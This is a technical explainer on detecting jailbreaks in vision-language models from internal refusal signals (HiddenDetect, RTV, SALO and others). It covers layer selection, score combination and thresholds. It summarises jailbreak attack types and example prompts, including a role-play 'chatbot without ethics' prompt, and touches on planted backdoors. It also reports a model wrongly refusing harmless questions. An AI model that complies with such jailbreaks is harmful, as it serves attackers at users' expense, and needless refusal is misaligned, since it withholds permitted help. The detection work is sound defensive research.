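Researchers disagree on whether the logit lens should include this step. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) include it. *LLM Microscope* (2025), *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and the HiddenDetect formula leave it out.

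Dividing by $\sigma(h)$ scales all the logits equally, so it cancels in the cosine and has no effect on $F_l$. The gains do affect it, because they stretch some coordinates more than others. Including them is equivalent to multiplying each column of $W_U$ by its gain. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) folds the step into the unembedding rows this way. In the five-token example, gains of 1 and 3 would turn the harmful hidden state (2, 1) into (2, 3) and lower its score from 0.95 to 0.73. The harmless score would stay at 0.27, since that hidden state has only one non-zero coordinate.

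Models that use the older LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, add a learned bias after the gain. The bias adds the same amounts to the logits for every request, so it doesn't scale with the rest, and $\sigma(h)$ no longer cancels.

Including the normalisation makes sense for a new detector, because the score at the last layer then reflects the logits that the model uses. Anyone reproducing the published results should instead follow the code, for which Jiang and colleagues give a GitHub address, since a paper's equations often simplify such steps. Either way, the operator has to choose the layer band and the threshold using the same convention as the running detector.

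### Layer numbers

Jiang and colleagues number the layers from 0 to $L-1$, so a 32-layer model ends at layer 31. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns 33 hidden states for such a model. The first is the input to layer 0, so the output of layer $l$ is at index $l+1$. Code that uses index $l$ gets the layer's input instead of its output.

The last of the 33 hidden states has usually been through the final normalisation already. Code that normalises all of them applies the gains twice at the last layer, and code that normalises none of them treats the last layer differently from the others. The simplest test is to compare the lens output at the last layer with the model's own logits, which should match if the code handles the normalisation correctly.

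### The position the detector reads

The detector reads the last position in the prompt, which in Vicuna's chat format is the colon after the assistant's label.

A small formatting mistake shifts the reading to a different token. If the software leaves out the closing label, the last position falls at the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect harmfulness more than refusal. A stray space after the colon can add another token, which becomes the last position. When an operator batches prompts and pads the shorter ones at the end, the last position in each shorter one holds padding.

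Images can also cause indexing errors. Some software represents the image by a single placeholder in the token list and replaces it with 576 image tokens inside the model, so a prompt of 60 listed tokens occupies 635 positions. Position 60 then holds an image token instead of the last prompt token, which can be found by counting from the end of the hidden states.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, provide the most direct evidence for reading one position. They trained detectors on the hidden states of LLaVA-1.6. At layer 16, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.977 using the last position alone, 0.908 using the average of the last five positions, and 0.727 using the average of all positions. They think that the safety signal is sparse and that averaging obscures it with irrelevant context.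 Their detectors learn from examples, so the size of the gap may differ for a cosine with a fixed word list.

Earlier positions can also contain useful signals. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), found that after chat training, words related to safety concerns appear in a Claude model's intermediate layers while it is still reading the user's message. An operator could score a few earlier positions too and check whether this catches attacks that scoring only the last position misses.

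### Early layers and other lenses

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because training does not require their hidden states to be decodable with $W_U$. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that rarer words dominate the lens's top predictions in these layers, and attributes this to the lens failing to decode the states. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers for similar reasons.

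The lens can also be biased towards certain words whatever the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compared the average probability that the lens gives each word with the average that the final layer gives it. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. If the lens is biased towards "Subject" at some layer for every request, all the scores at that layer rise together. Subtracting the mean score of the safe examples from that of the unsafe ones removes this constant shift, but it doesn't restore a refusal signal that the lens fails to decode.

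In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. This would be a serious flaw in a detector applied to the user's own words, because "criminal" in the message would raise the score of "criminal" on the list. At the last prompt position, the token is a colon or a chat marker, so echoing it wouldn't raise the refusal words' scores.

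The established remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer and computes the logits from $A_l h_l + b_l$ instead of $h_l$. Training pushes these logits to match the model's final ones, so it needs ordinary text but no labels. It took 250 steps and about 66 million tokens. Matrices and vectors trained on the base model LLaMA-13B also worked well on Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of it. An operator might therefore be able to reuse existing ones for a VLM built on a similar model, but the Vicuna test used only text.

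A lens that predicts the final output more faithfully is not necessarily better for detecting jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak ends in a helpful answer, so a lens trained to predict that answer could hide the traces of refusal that the detector needs. Petrowitsch and colleagues report a related criticism by Gurnee and colleagues, that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the final answer. However, the paper that introduced the tuned lens used the sequence of its predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input, often with almost perfect accuracy. The tuned lens therefore keeps some information about attacks, though that detector used the whole sequence of predictions and not refusal words.

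Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens is a newer alternative. It uses a matrix $J_l$ that estimates how a small change to the hidden state at layer $l$ would affect the final hidden states, averaged over many ordinary texts. It then applies $W_U$ to $J_l h_l$. In HiddenDetect, this would replace the fixed direction $d$ with a layer-specific direction $J_l^\top d$ and would not require labelled prompts.

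Fitting takes a lot of compute. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages, each requiring one backward pass per hidden-state coordinate. A model with 4,096 coordinates would need about 1.2 million backward passes, although the operator can batch them and needs to run them only once per model. The readings also remain noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

It is uncertain whether the Jacobian lens would improve refusal scores. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model by further training. They compared the hidden states of the altered and original models. The lens made the words that revealed the backdoor more prominent when the backdoor produced a fixed reply or promoted a topic, but not when it made the model comply with harmful requests, which is the case closest to a jailbreak. An operator who doesn't want to fit anything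 can keep the plain logit lens and avoid the early layers.

### What the scores cost

The operator can avoid most of the 131 million multiplications that the logit lens takes per layer, because the score needs only the sum of the refusal logits and the length of the logit vector. With $d$ and $G$ computed in advance,

$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot d}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{h_l^\top G\, h_l}},$$

which takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly an eighth as many. The matrix $G$ takes up 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. To include the final normalisation or centre the logits, the operator changes $W_U$ first and then computes $d$ and $G$ from the new matrix.

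The table compares these costs with the model's own pass over the prompt, for 635 positions and about 7 billion multiplications per position.

| Computation | Multiplications per request |
|---|---|
| The model's pass over the prompt | 4.4 trillion |
| Logit lens at every position, 32 layers | 2.7 trillion |
| Logit lens at the last position, 32 layers | 4.2 billion |
| Precomputed $d$ and $G$ at the last position, 32 layers | 0.5 billion |

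Applying the lens at the last position adds only about 0.1% to the computation, even with the direct method. Applying it to the whole prompt and then discarding every other position needlessly adds much more.

The number of operations alone doesn't determine the running time. Jiang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect's overhead as minimal but report no timings. Hua and colleagues measured 0.638 seconds for LLaVA-1.6's pass over a prompt and 0.026 seconds, or 4% of that, for the faster of their two detectors. Most of the 0.026 seconds went on a network with about a million parameters, which accounts for a negligible share of the multiplications. Fixed overhead, such as starting the computation and moving data, probably took most of that time, and HiddenDetect would have similar overhead. A few extra hundredths of a second per request would still be small compared with the time the model needs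 to write a reply.

The scores are ready before the model generates its first token, so when a request scores below the threshold, the model can continue from the same pass. If the operator blocks the request, the model never writes the reply, which can save much more computation than the check uses. An operator willing to modify the model's code could save a little more by stopping the pass at the last layer the detector scores.

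## Choosing which layers to use

Refusal scores separate harmful from harmless requests much better at some layers than at others. Jiang and colleagues use their 12 example prompts to choose the band of layers.

### The 12 example prompts

The harmful and the harmless group each have four prompts with a picture and two that are text only.

Two of the harmful pictures have a phrase at the bottom that names a crime, and the typed message asks for the steps to commit it. A third shows a heading about illegal surveillance above an empty numbered list for the model to fill in. The fourth shows a magazine, and the request is for a pornographic story to go with it. One of the two text-only prompts presses the model to explain how to tamper with medical records, saying that time is short. The other tells it to play a chatbot without ethics and then asks about ethnic cleansing.

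The harmless picture prompts are ordinary questions, such as what $x$ is in an equation or which animal is not a sheep. The two text-only prompts ask for help with a birthday cake and for a description of a rabbit in a field.

Both groups have the same mix of pictures and text, so a layer that responds only to the presence of a picture gains no advantage. But the groups also differ in ways other than harm. At least three of the four harmful pictures contain words that the model must read to understand the request, while the equation is the only harmless picture that clearly does. The harmful text prompts are long and pushy, while each harmless one is a single sentence. None of the harmless prompts mentions crime or danger. A layer could therefore look useful just because its refusal scores rise with printed words, pressure or mentions of crime and danger.

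Better-matched harmless examples would reduce this problem. These could include a picture with "bake sourdough bread" printed at the bottom and the same request for steps, or a question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs.

The choice of harmful examples matters too. The empty numbered list is the format of FigStep, an attack that prints the harmful request in a picture. Two of the paper's four test sets come from FigStep, so the detector has a mild advantage on them. The examples Jiang and colleagues list include no pictures with deliberately altered pixels, so that kind of attack did not influence the choice of layers.

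### The discrepancy and the band rule

For each layer, the discrepancy is the mean refusal score of the harmful examples minus the mean of the harmless ones:

$$D_l = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{p \in \text{unsafe}} F_l(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{p \in \text{safe}} F_l(p).$$

Jiang and colleagues found that the discrepancy is positive in many layers beyond the early ones, rises through the middle of the network and falls towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers detect the harm and that later layers dilute the signal while producing a relevant reply, but they don't test this.

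They use the last layer's discrepancy, $D_{L-1}$, as the baseline. The layer band runs from layer $s$ to layer $e$, where

$$s = \min\{l : D_l > D_{L-1}\}, \qquad e = \max\{l : D_l > D_{L-1}\}.$$

The range runs from the first to the last layer whose discrepancy exceeds that of the model's final layer.

A diagram in the paper gives scores at five layers for a malicious request and a benign one. The detector flags high scores, so the row with the higher scores should be the malicious request. The example below shows how the rule works, using one request to stand in for each group of examples.

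| Layer | Malicious request | Benign request | Discrepancy | Above 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.001 | No |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | No |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.009 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.013 | Yes |
| 5 (last) | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.008 | No |

The band consists of layers 3 and 4, but this depends heavily on the malicious request's score at the last layer, which is 0.014. If the score were 0.016, the baseline would be 0.010 and only layer 4 would remain. If it were 0.010, the baseline would be 0.004 and layer 2 would join the band. If it were 0.020, the baseline would be 0.014, which no layer exceeds, so there would be no band.

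### Weaknesses of the rule

The rule can never select the last layer, because it only selects layers whose value is greater than the last layer's. This is often sensible, since the last layer is where a successful jailbreak has to change the output. Jiang and colleagues also found that many FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.6 scored lower than harmless picture questions at the last layer. But the rule would exclude the last layer even in a model where that layer separated attacks from harmless inputs well.

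If the discrepancy is highest at the last layer, the rule selects no layers. Jiang and colleagues don't provide a fallback. One option is to keep every layer whose discrepancy is at least half the maximum.

The opposite problem arises when the last layer's discrepancy is close to zero or negative. Almost every layer then exceeds it, including early ones where the logit lens is unreliable, so the band can cover most of the network. This could easily happen if the harmful examples are successful jailbreaks, because the model is about to comply and its last layer may hardly favour refusal words.

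The rule also keeps every layer between $s$ and $e$, even those that barely separate the groups. Suppose layers 0 to 7 have discrepancies of 0.001, 0.009, 0.002, 0.003, 0.010, 0.015, 0.012 and 0.008. Layers 1, 4, 5 and 6 exceed the last layer's 0.008, so the band is layers 1 to 6, including the weak layers 2 and 3. Lowering layer 1's discrepancy by just 0.002 would halve the band to layers 4 to 6. Taking the longest unbroken run of qualifying layers avoids this, as does ignoring the first third of the network.

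The discrepancy compares averages and ignores how much the scores vary within each group. Suppose one layer has a discrepancy of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.010 in each group, while a second has a discrepancy of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The rule selects the first layer, but if the scores are normally distributed, that layer's AUROC is about 0.76 and the second layer's is about 0.96. An operator with more than a handful of labelled examples could rank the layers by AUROC instead.

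### Testing whether the band is stable

Averages over six prompts are noisy. If a layer's score varies between prompts of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.006, the mean of six has a standard error of about 0.0024, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.0035. That is nearly as large as the differences in discrepancy from one layer to the next in the five-layer example, which are 0.004 or 0.005. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more reliable than this, because the same 12 prompts go through every layer and a prompt that scores high at one layer tends to score high at the next. Even so, replacing a few of the 12 prompts could easily shift the band.

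Resampling is a cheap way to find out:

1. Run the 12 prompts once and store the score of each prompt at each layer. For a 32-layer model, this is 384 numbers.
2. Draw six harmful and six harmless prompts at random from the originals, allowing repeats. Draw the picture prompts and the text prompts separately, so that each group still has four and two.
3. Compute the discrepancies and the band for this draw.
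4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and count how often each layer falls inside the band.

The model runs only in step 1, so the remaining steps take seconds. If layers 18 to 27 are in nearly every band and layer 9 is in one of twenty, the operator can safely drop layer 9. If the counts fall off gradually with no clear edge, 12 prompts aren't enough. Leaving out one prompt at a time is simpler and can show whether a single example, such as the role-play prompt, determines where the band starts.

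A band of layers may be stable when these 12 prompts are resampled and still be wrong for inputs they don't include, such as images with altered pixels or harmless questions about weapons. Only new examples can test that, and each needs only one pass through the model, so there is little reason to stop at 12.

### The published bands and the ablation experiment

For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the rule selects layers 16 to 29, which are 14 of the model's 32 layers, so neither layer 30 nor any layer before 16 had a higher discrepancy than the last layer. Jiang and colleagues give no bands for the other two models they tested. Hua and colleagues ran HiddenDetect as a baseline for their own detectors, using layers 22 to 26 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 18 to 24 in InternVL3-8B. All three bands start in the middle of the network or later, but they range from five to 14 layers wide, so an operator can't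 reuse one model's band in another.

To test whether the band matters, Jiang and colleagues compared a detector that adds up the scores in the band with one that adds up the scores of all layers and one that uses only the layers outside the band. They used three sets of attacks. FigTxt contains FigStep requests as plain text, FigImg contains them printed in pictures, and MM-SafetyBench contains harmful requests with related pictures. The harmless inputs always came from MM-Vet, a general test of VLM abilities. The table gives the AUROC.

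| Layers used | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the band | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| Band only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

The band gives the best result on every set, but the benefit varies. On MM-SafetyBench, using all layers is almost as good. On FigImg, the layers outside the band do no better than chance, and including them removes most of the detector's ability to identify the attack.

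Layers with no signal can hurt detection this much because their scores still vary from one input to the next. Suppose the sum over the band averages 0.112 higher for attacks than for harmless inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each group. If the sums are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi\big(0.112/(0.08\sqrt{2})\big) \approx 0.84$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Suppose we then add layers whose summed scores have the same mean in both groups and vary independently of the band's sum, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap stays at 0.112, but the standard deviation of the total rises to 0.17 and the AUROC falls to 0.68.

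The experiment shows that the band works better than using all the layers or only those outside it. It doesn't show that the rule picks the best band, because Jiang and colleagues didn't try nearby alternatives, such as layers 18 to 27 or the five layers with the highest discrepancy. Their plots for LLaVA-1.6 suggest that a narrower band might work for some attacks, since FigStep attacks and MM-Vet questions begin to separate by layer 10 and are furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. (The paper also describes the benign questions as closer to refusal in these layers, which contradicts the rest of its account and is probably a slip.) The comparison also uses only one set of harmless inputs, MM-Vet, whose questions all include a picture. The FigTxt attacks have no picture, so part of the FigTxt result may come from that difference.

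### Strengthening the layers in the band

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the layers in the band influence refusal. They multiplied these layers' weights in LLaVA-1.6 by 1.1 or 1.2 and counted how many harmless questions containing alarming words the model refused. Every question came with the same picture, which contained an instruction to answer the text safely and helpfully. The unaltered model refused 33 questions.

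| Layers strengthened | Refusals with weights × 1.1 | Refusals with weights × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 22 | 40 | 39 |
| 23 to 29 | 43 | 44 |
| 16 to 29 | 47 | 49 |

Strengthening these layers made the model refuse more, and strengthening the whole band had the largest effect. Unlike the ablation experiment, this test provides causal evidence, but the evidence is weak. Jiang and colleagues don't report what happens when they strengthen layers outside the band. If scaling layers 2 to 15 also added a dozen refusals, layers 16 to 29 would not be special. They also don't report the total number of questions, so the refusal rate is unknown. Also, a layer can influence refusal without its refusal score being useful for detection. Every question in this test was harmless, so the extra refusals were all mistakes.

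### Later refusal signals in image-based jailbreaks

Jiang and colleagues found that refusal signals peak later in jailbreaks, and latest in those with generated pictures. They gave the model requests directly and as jailbreaks, with and without pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and measured the refusal score at each layer. Direct requests scored higher throughout, and the jailbreaks peaked close to the last layer. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later, although the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from merging picture and text. If so, a band chosen with text prompts alone would probably sit too early for image-based attacks, which is a good reason to include pictures among the examples. The finding is also in tension with the band rule, which excludes the last layers, because the refusal signal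 of these attacks is strongest close to them.

### Choosing layers by how well they separate hidden states

Hua and colleagues choose layers without using refusal words. They take 100 pairs of text prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and the harmful one asks how to snipe a person there. Such pairs largely remove the differences in topic and style that affect the 12 prompts of HiddenDetect. At each layer, they take the hidden states at the last position and compute three measures of how well the two groups separate:

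- **Margin.** A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best divides the groups. The margin is $2/\|w\|$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, and it measures the width of the gap around the boundary.
- **Silhouette score.** For each prompt, let $a$ be the average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b$ the average distance to the other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all prompts. A prompt with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.6.
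- **Distance ratio.** This is the distance between the two group means, divided by the average distance between prompts within a group.

The three measures have different scales, so Hua and colleagues convert each one before averaging them. They subtract the median over all layers, divide by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the layers) and apply

$$\hat{m} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\tilde{m}}}$$

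to the result $\tilde{m}$. A layer at the median gets 0.5 on that measure. If the median silhouette score is 0.2 and the interquartile range is 0.1, a layer with a silhouette score of 0.3 gets about 0.88.

Hidden states tend to grow in length from layer to layer, and the margin grows with them, so it favours later layers unless the operator first scales the states to equal length. The silhouette score and the distance ratio don't have this problem.

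The method selects layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6 and layers 20 to 22 in both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. In LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, the last selected layer is the first layer of the HiddenDetect band. A plausible reason for selecting earlier layers is that the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests separate before the difference shows up as refusal words. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that classifiers can detect harmful questions within the first few layers, while negative words appear only in the middle layers.

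Hua and colleagues compared their layer scores with their detectors' performance at each layer and found correlations above 0.8 in both LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They also plotted HiddenDetect's discrepancy and concluded that it was worse at identifying the best layers. However, they judged it by the performance of detectors trained on hidden states, whereas the discrepancy is meant to find layers where refusal words separate the groups. The comparison is a good reason not to use the discrepancy to choose layers for a trained detector, but it doesn't show which layers are best for HiddenDetect.

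Carefully matched pairs may not be essential. Hua and colleagues still found the same middle region when they used 100 random harmless instructions and 100 random harmful ones, among other variations. A HiddenDetect operator could use the data without the three measures by computing the discrepancy on 100 matched pairs. But the pairs are text only, so adding some with pictures would be important.

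### Spacing the layers evenly

Gan and colleagues' JDJN, the detector that trains a classifier on a small set of neurons, samples layers at regular intervals instead of searching for the best region. It uses every fifth layer, starting with the first, in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and every third layer in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

The method combines layers from different depths because no single layer worked for everything. Classifiers trained on single layers were almost all close to 100% accurate on the kinds of attacks and harmless inputs they had seen in training. But on six datasets, some of them new, the Janus-Pro classifiers had a worst-dataset accuracy below 80% at every layer.

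Gan and colleagues then compared five ways of picking the same number of layers in LLaVA-1.5 and Janus-Pro: evenly spaced, random, the first ones, the last ones, and those around layer 20, a choice taken from the HiddenDetect paper. They ranked the methods by their lowest accuracy across the six sets. Even spacing was best in most settings. The first layers did much worse in LLaVA-1.5, and the layers around 20 did much worse in Janus-Pro. Random layers gave stable results, though not as good as evenly spaced ones.

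This is evidence against copying a band from one model to another, but not against the band rule, since Gan and colleagues describe taking layers around 20 for Janus-Pro rather than running the rule on it. Even spacing doesn't look promising for HiddenDetect either. A trained classifier can give uninformative layers little weight, but HiddenDetect adds up the scores without learned weights, so those layers contribute noise. The fall from 0.830 to 0.640 on FigImg shows how much this can hurt detection.

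### Finding layers by intervening in the model

Hu and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to choose layers for SALO, a trained detector for text-only models. They ran the model on two matching prompts, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They then copied hidden states from the bomb run into the cake run, three adjacent layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused to explain how to make a cake. If it did, the copied states were enough to cause a refusal. They repeated this on 40 pairs of prompts to find which layers had the strongest effect.

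On this basis, SALO reads layers 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy changed little when Hu and colleagues moved the Qwen window two layers up or down. Narrowing the window to layers 10 to 15 had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.860 on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless questions with alarming wording. For this kind of detector, covering enough of the middle layers seems to matter more than exactly where the window starts and ends.

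SALO's windows start and end earlier than HiddenDetect's band for LLaVA-1.6, and causal tracing suggests why. The strongest effect came from the middle layers at the position just after the harmful word. At later positions in the prompt, it moved to deeper layers. HiddenDetect reads only the last position, so one would expect the refusal signal there to sit deeper in the network. This explanation is tentative because the comparison is between different models, and none of the models Hu and colleagues used takes images.

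The effect was also weaker at the last position. Hu and colleagues copied three layers at a single position in Llama-3.2-3B. At best, the model refused more than 60% of the harmless prompts when that position was just after the harmful word, and about 30% when it was the last. Choosing better layers can't fully make up for this, because the band only determines which of the last position's scores the detector uses.

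## Combining the layer scores and setting the threshold

For each request, the detector gets several refusal scores from the layer band (14 in LLaVA-1.6). It combines them into one band score and compares that score with a threshold.

### The trapezoidal rule

Jiang and colleagues treat the layer refusal scores as points on a curve and take the area under the curve across the band. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips beneath them. Each strip is one layer wide, so its area is the average of its two scores:

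$$S = \sum_{l=s}^{e-1} \frac{F_l + F_{l+1}}{2} = \sum_{l=s}^{e} F_l \;-\; \frac{F_s + F_e}{2}.$$

The result is the sum of the layer scores minus half the first score and half the last. The paper's formula labels this area "AUC", but it is a score for one request and is unrelated to the AUROC.

In the five-layer example, the band consists of layers 3 and 4. The malicious request scores 0.015 and 0.020 there, so its band score is 0.0175. The benign request scores 0.006 and 0.007, for a band score of 0.0065. A threshold of 0.012, halfway between the two band scores, flags the malicious request but not the benign one.

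Simply summing the layer scores would give 0.035 and 0.013. The order is the same, but the benign request now also exceeds 0.012, so a threshold works only with the rule it was set for. The trapezoidal rule also fails if the band has only one layer, because there are no strips to add up and every request scores zero. In that case, code should use the layer's own score.

Jiang and colleagues used a plain sum instead of the trapezoidal rule in their ablation experiment and describe the effect as negligible. For the two image-based attack sets, both experiments took their harmless inputs from MM-Vet. The trapezoidal rule gave AUROCs of 0.846 (FigImg) and 0.997 (MM-SafetyBench), while the sum gave 0.830 and 0.977. These gaps are surprisingly large for two rules that differ only in how much weight they give layers 16 and 29, so the experiments may have differed in some other way. An operator can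 apply both rules to the same stored scores to see whether the choice matters.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to another model

If every layer in a band of $n$ layers scores about $c$, the band score is about $(n-1)c$. The table gives the band scores for a request that scores 0.02 at every layer, using the three bands that Hua and colleagues used for HiddenDetect.

| Model | Layers in the band | Band score |
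|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 14 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3 | 7 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.15 would flag this request in LLaVA-1.6 but not in the other two models. Dividing the band score by $n-1$ removes the effect of band length. It doesn't change the order of requests within a model, so the AUROC stays the same.

The threshold still doesn't carry over from one model to another, because a larger vocabulary lowers the layer scores. If 20 refusal tokens stand out equally in two models, the one with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has scores less than half as high as the one with 32,000.

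### Mean, maximum and standardised scores

For a fixed band, the mean of the layer scores ranks requests in the same order as the sum. The maximum can rank them differently, as in this example with a band of five layers.

| Request | Layer refusal scores | Trapezoidal | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Jailbreak with a brief refusal signal | 0, 0, 0.04, 0, 0 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
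| Harmless question about a crime | 0.012 at every layer | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The trapezoidal rule and the mean both rank the harmless question above the jailbreak, while the maximum ranks the jailbreak highest. But the maximum is more vulnerable to noise, because an unusually high score at one layer is enough to flag a harmless request.

Results from SALO, the text-only detector by Hu and colleagues, provide some evidence for using the maximum. SALO slides small trained filters over the hidden states of many layers and token positions and keeps each filter's highest response. When Hu and colleagues used the average instead, detection of AutoDAN, an attack that writes natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, fell from 100% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the averaged tokens carried no refusal signal. HiddenDetect uses only one token position and has already discarded most of the uninformative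 layers, so averaging should hurt it much less.

A different problem with adding up layer scores is that some layers vary more than others. Suppose harmless requests average 0.030 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 0.020, and 0.005 at another, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A new request scores 0.050 and 0.013. It is one standard deviation above average at the first layer and four at the second. If the layers vary independently, its plain sum is only about 1.4 standard deviations above average, because the noisy first layer dominates. Standardising each score first,

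$$z_l = \frac{F_l - \mu_l}{\sigma_l},$$

and then adding gives a total about 3.5 standard deviations above average. The means $\mu_l$ and standard deviations $\sigma_l$ can come from the same harmless inputs that the operator uses to set the threshold.

Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs supports this step. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) standardises the layer scores and takes the largest positive value instead of adding the raw scores, whose scales differ. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) argues that standardising is only a partial fix because the scores can also be distributed differently at each layer. It proposes normalising transformations for single layers, pairs of layers or all layers together.

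The best layer may change with the input, which is a reason to combine scores from several layers instead of picking one. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) found that each layer's performance in a text classifier varied considerably with the type of unfamiliar text, and that the last layer was rarely best.

### Treating the layer scores as a vector

Adding up the scores discards the pattern they form across layers. *Revisiting JBShield* keeps this pattern in a detector called RTV, built for the text model Llama-3-8B. RTV measures the cosine between the hidden state and a difference-in-means refusal direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32) and the last five token positions. This gives a vector $f$ of 15 numbers for each prompt.

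From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, RTV estimates each group's mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new prompt from each group:

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}.$$

For example, suppose harmless requests average 0.006 at one layer and 0.007 at the next, with a standard deviation of 0.002 at each and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A request with scores of 0.010 and 0.011 is two standard deviations above average at both layers, and its distance is about 2.1. A request with scores of 0.010 and 0.003 is two standard deviations above average at the first layer and two below at the second. The sum of its scores is average, but its distance is about 8.9 because harmless requests almost never show that pattern.

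RTV's score is the smaller of the distances to the two groups, so it flags prompts that are far from both. A plain harmful request is close to the harmful group, so RTV doesn't flag it and leaves the model to refuse it. An operator who wants to flag plain harmful requests too could instead use the distance to harmless inputs minus the distance to known attacks. Hua and colleagues do this in one of their trained detectors, although they compare compressed hidden states instead of cosines.

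The distance also ignores whether a request scores above or below the harmless average. In the example above, a request scoring 0.002 and 0.003 is as far from that average as one scoring 0.010 and 0.011, although the lower scores mean an unusually weak refusal signal, which a harmless request could easily have.

The method needs more data than the area does. For a band of 14 layers, it must estimate 14 means and 105 variances and covariances for each group, and six safe and six unsafe prompts are too few for that. *Revisiting JBShield* stabilises its estimates by pulling the covariance matrix towards a simpler one, and gives 40 prompts as the minimum for calibration. With only the 12 published examples, the area or a mean is the better choice.

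### Setting the threshold from harmless inputs

Jiang and colleagues call the threshold "configurable" and give no value. The most direct way to choose one is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable:

1. Collect harmless requests that resemble what users send, leaving out any that helped to choose the tokens or the layers.
2. Compute the band score of each one.
3. Choose a target FPR, such as 1%.
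4. Sort the scores and set the threshold so that this share lies above it. With 1,000 requests and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, and ten requests exceed it.
5. Run a set of known attacks to find the TPR at this threshold.

The threshold depends only on requests assumed to be harmless, so new kinds of attack don't change it. However, high-scoring attacks mistakenly included among those requests raise it. If five of the 1,000 requests are really attacks with very high scores, only five harmless requests exceed the threshold. The detector then raises fewer false alarms than the operator intended, but misses more attacks.

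RTV uses a variant of this method. It sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the pooled scores of its harmless and harmful calibration prompts, because it should let both kinds through.

### Setting the threshold from labelled attacks

With labelled attacks as well as harmless inputs, an operator can try every possible threshold and keep the one that performs best. Hua and colleagues do this for their own detectors. They hold out part of the training data and maximise a weighted combination of two measures, balanced accuracy and F1:

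$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks the detector flags, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of harmless inputs it flags. The table shows both measures for the earlier example of four attacks and five harmless inputs.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
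|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 25% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 75% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.42 | 100% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.42 scores best on both measures, but the detector then flags two of the five harmless inputs, which few services could accept. Balanced accuracy gives a one-point rise in FPR the same weight as a one-point fall in TPR, although most requests to a real service are harmless.

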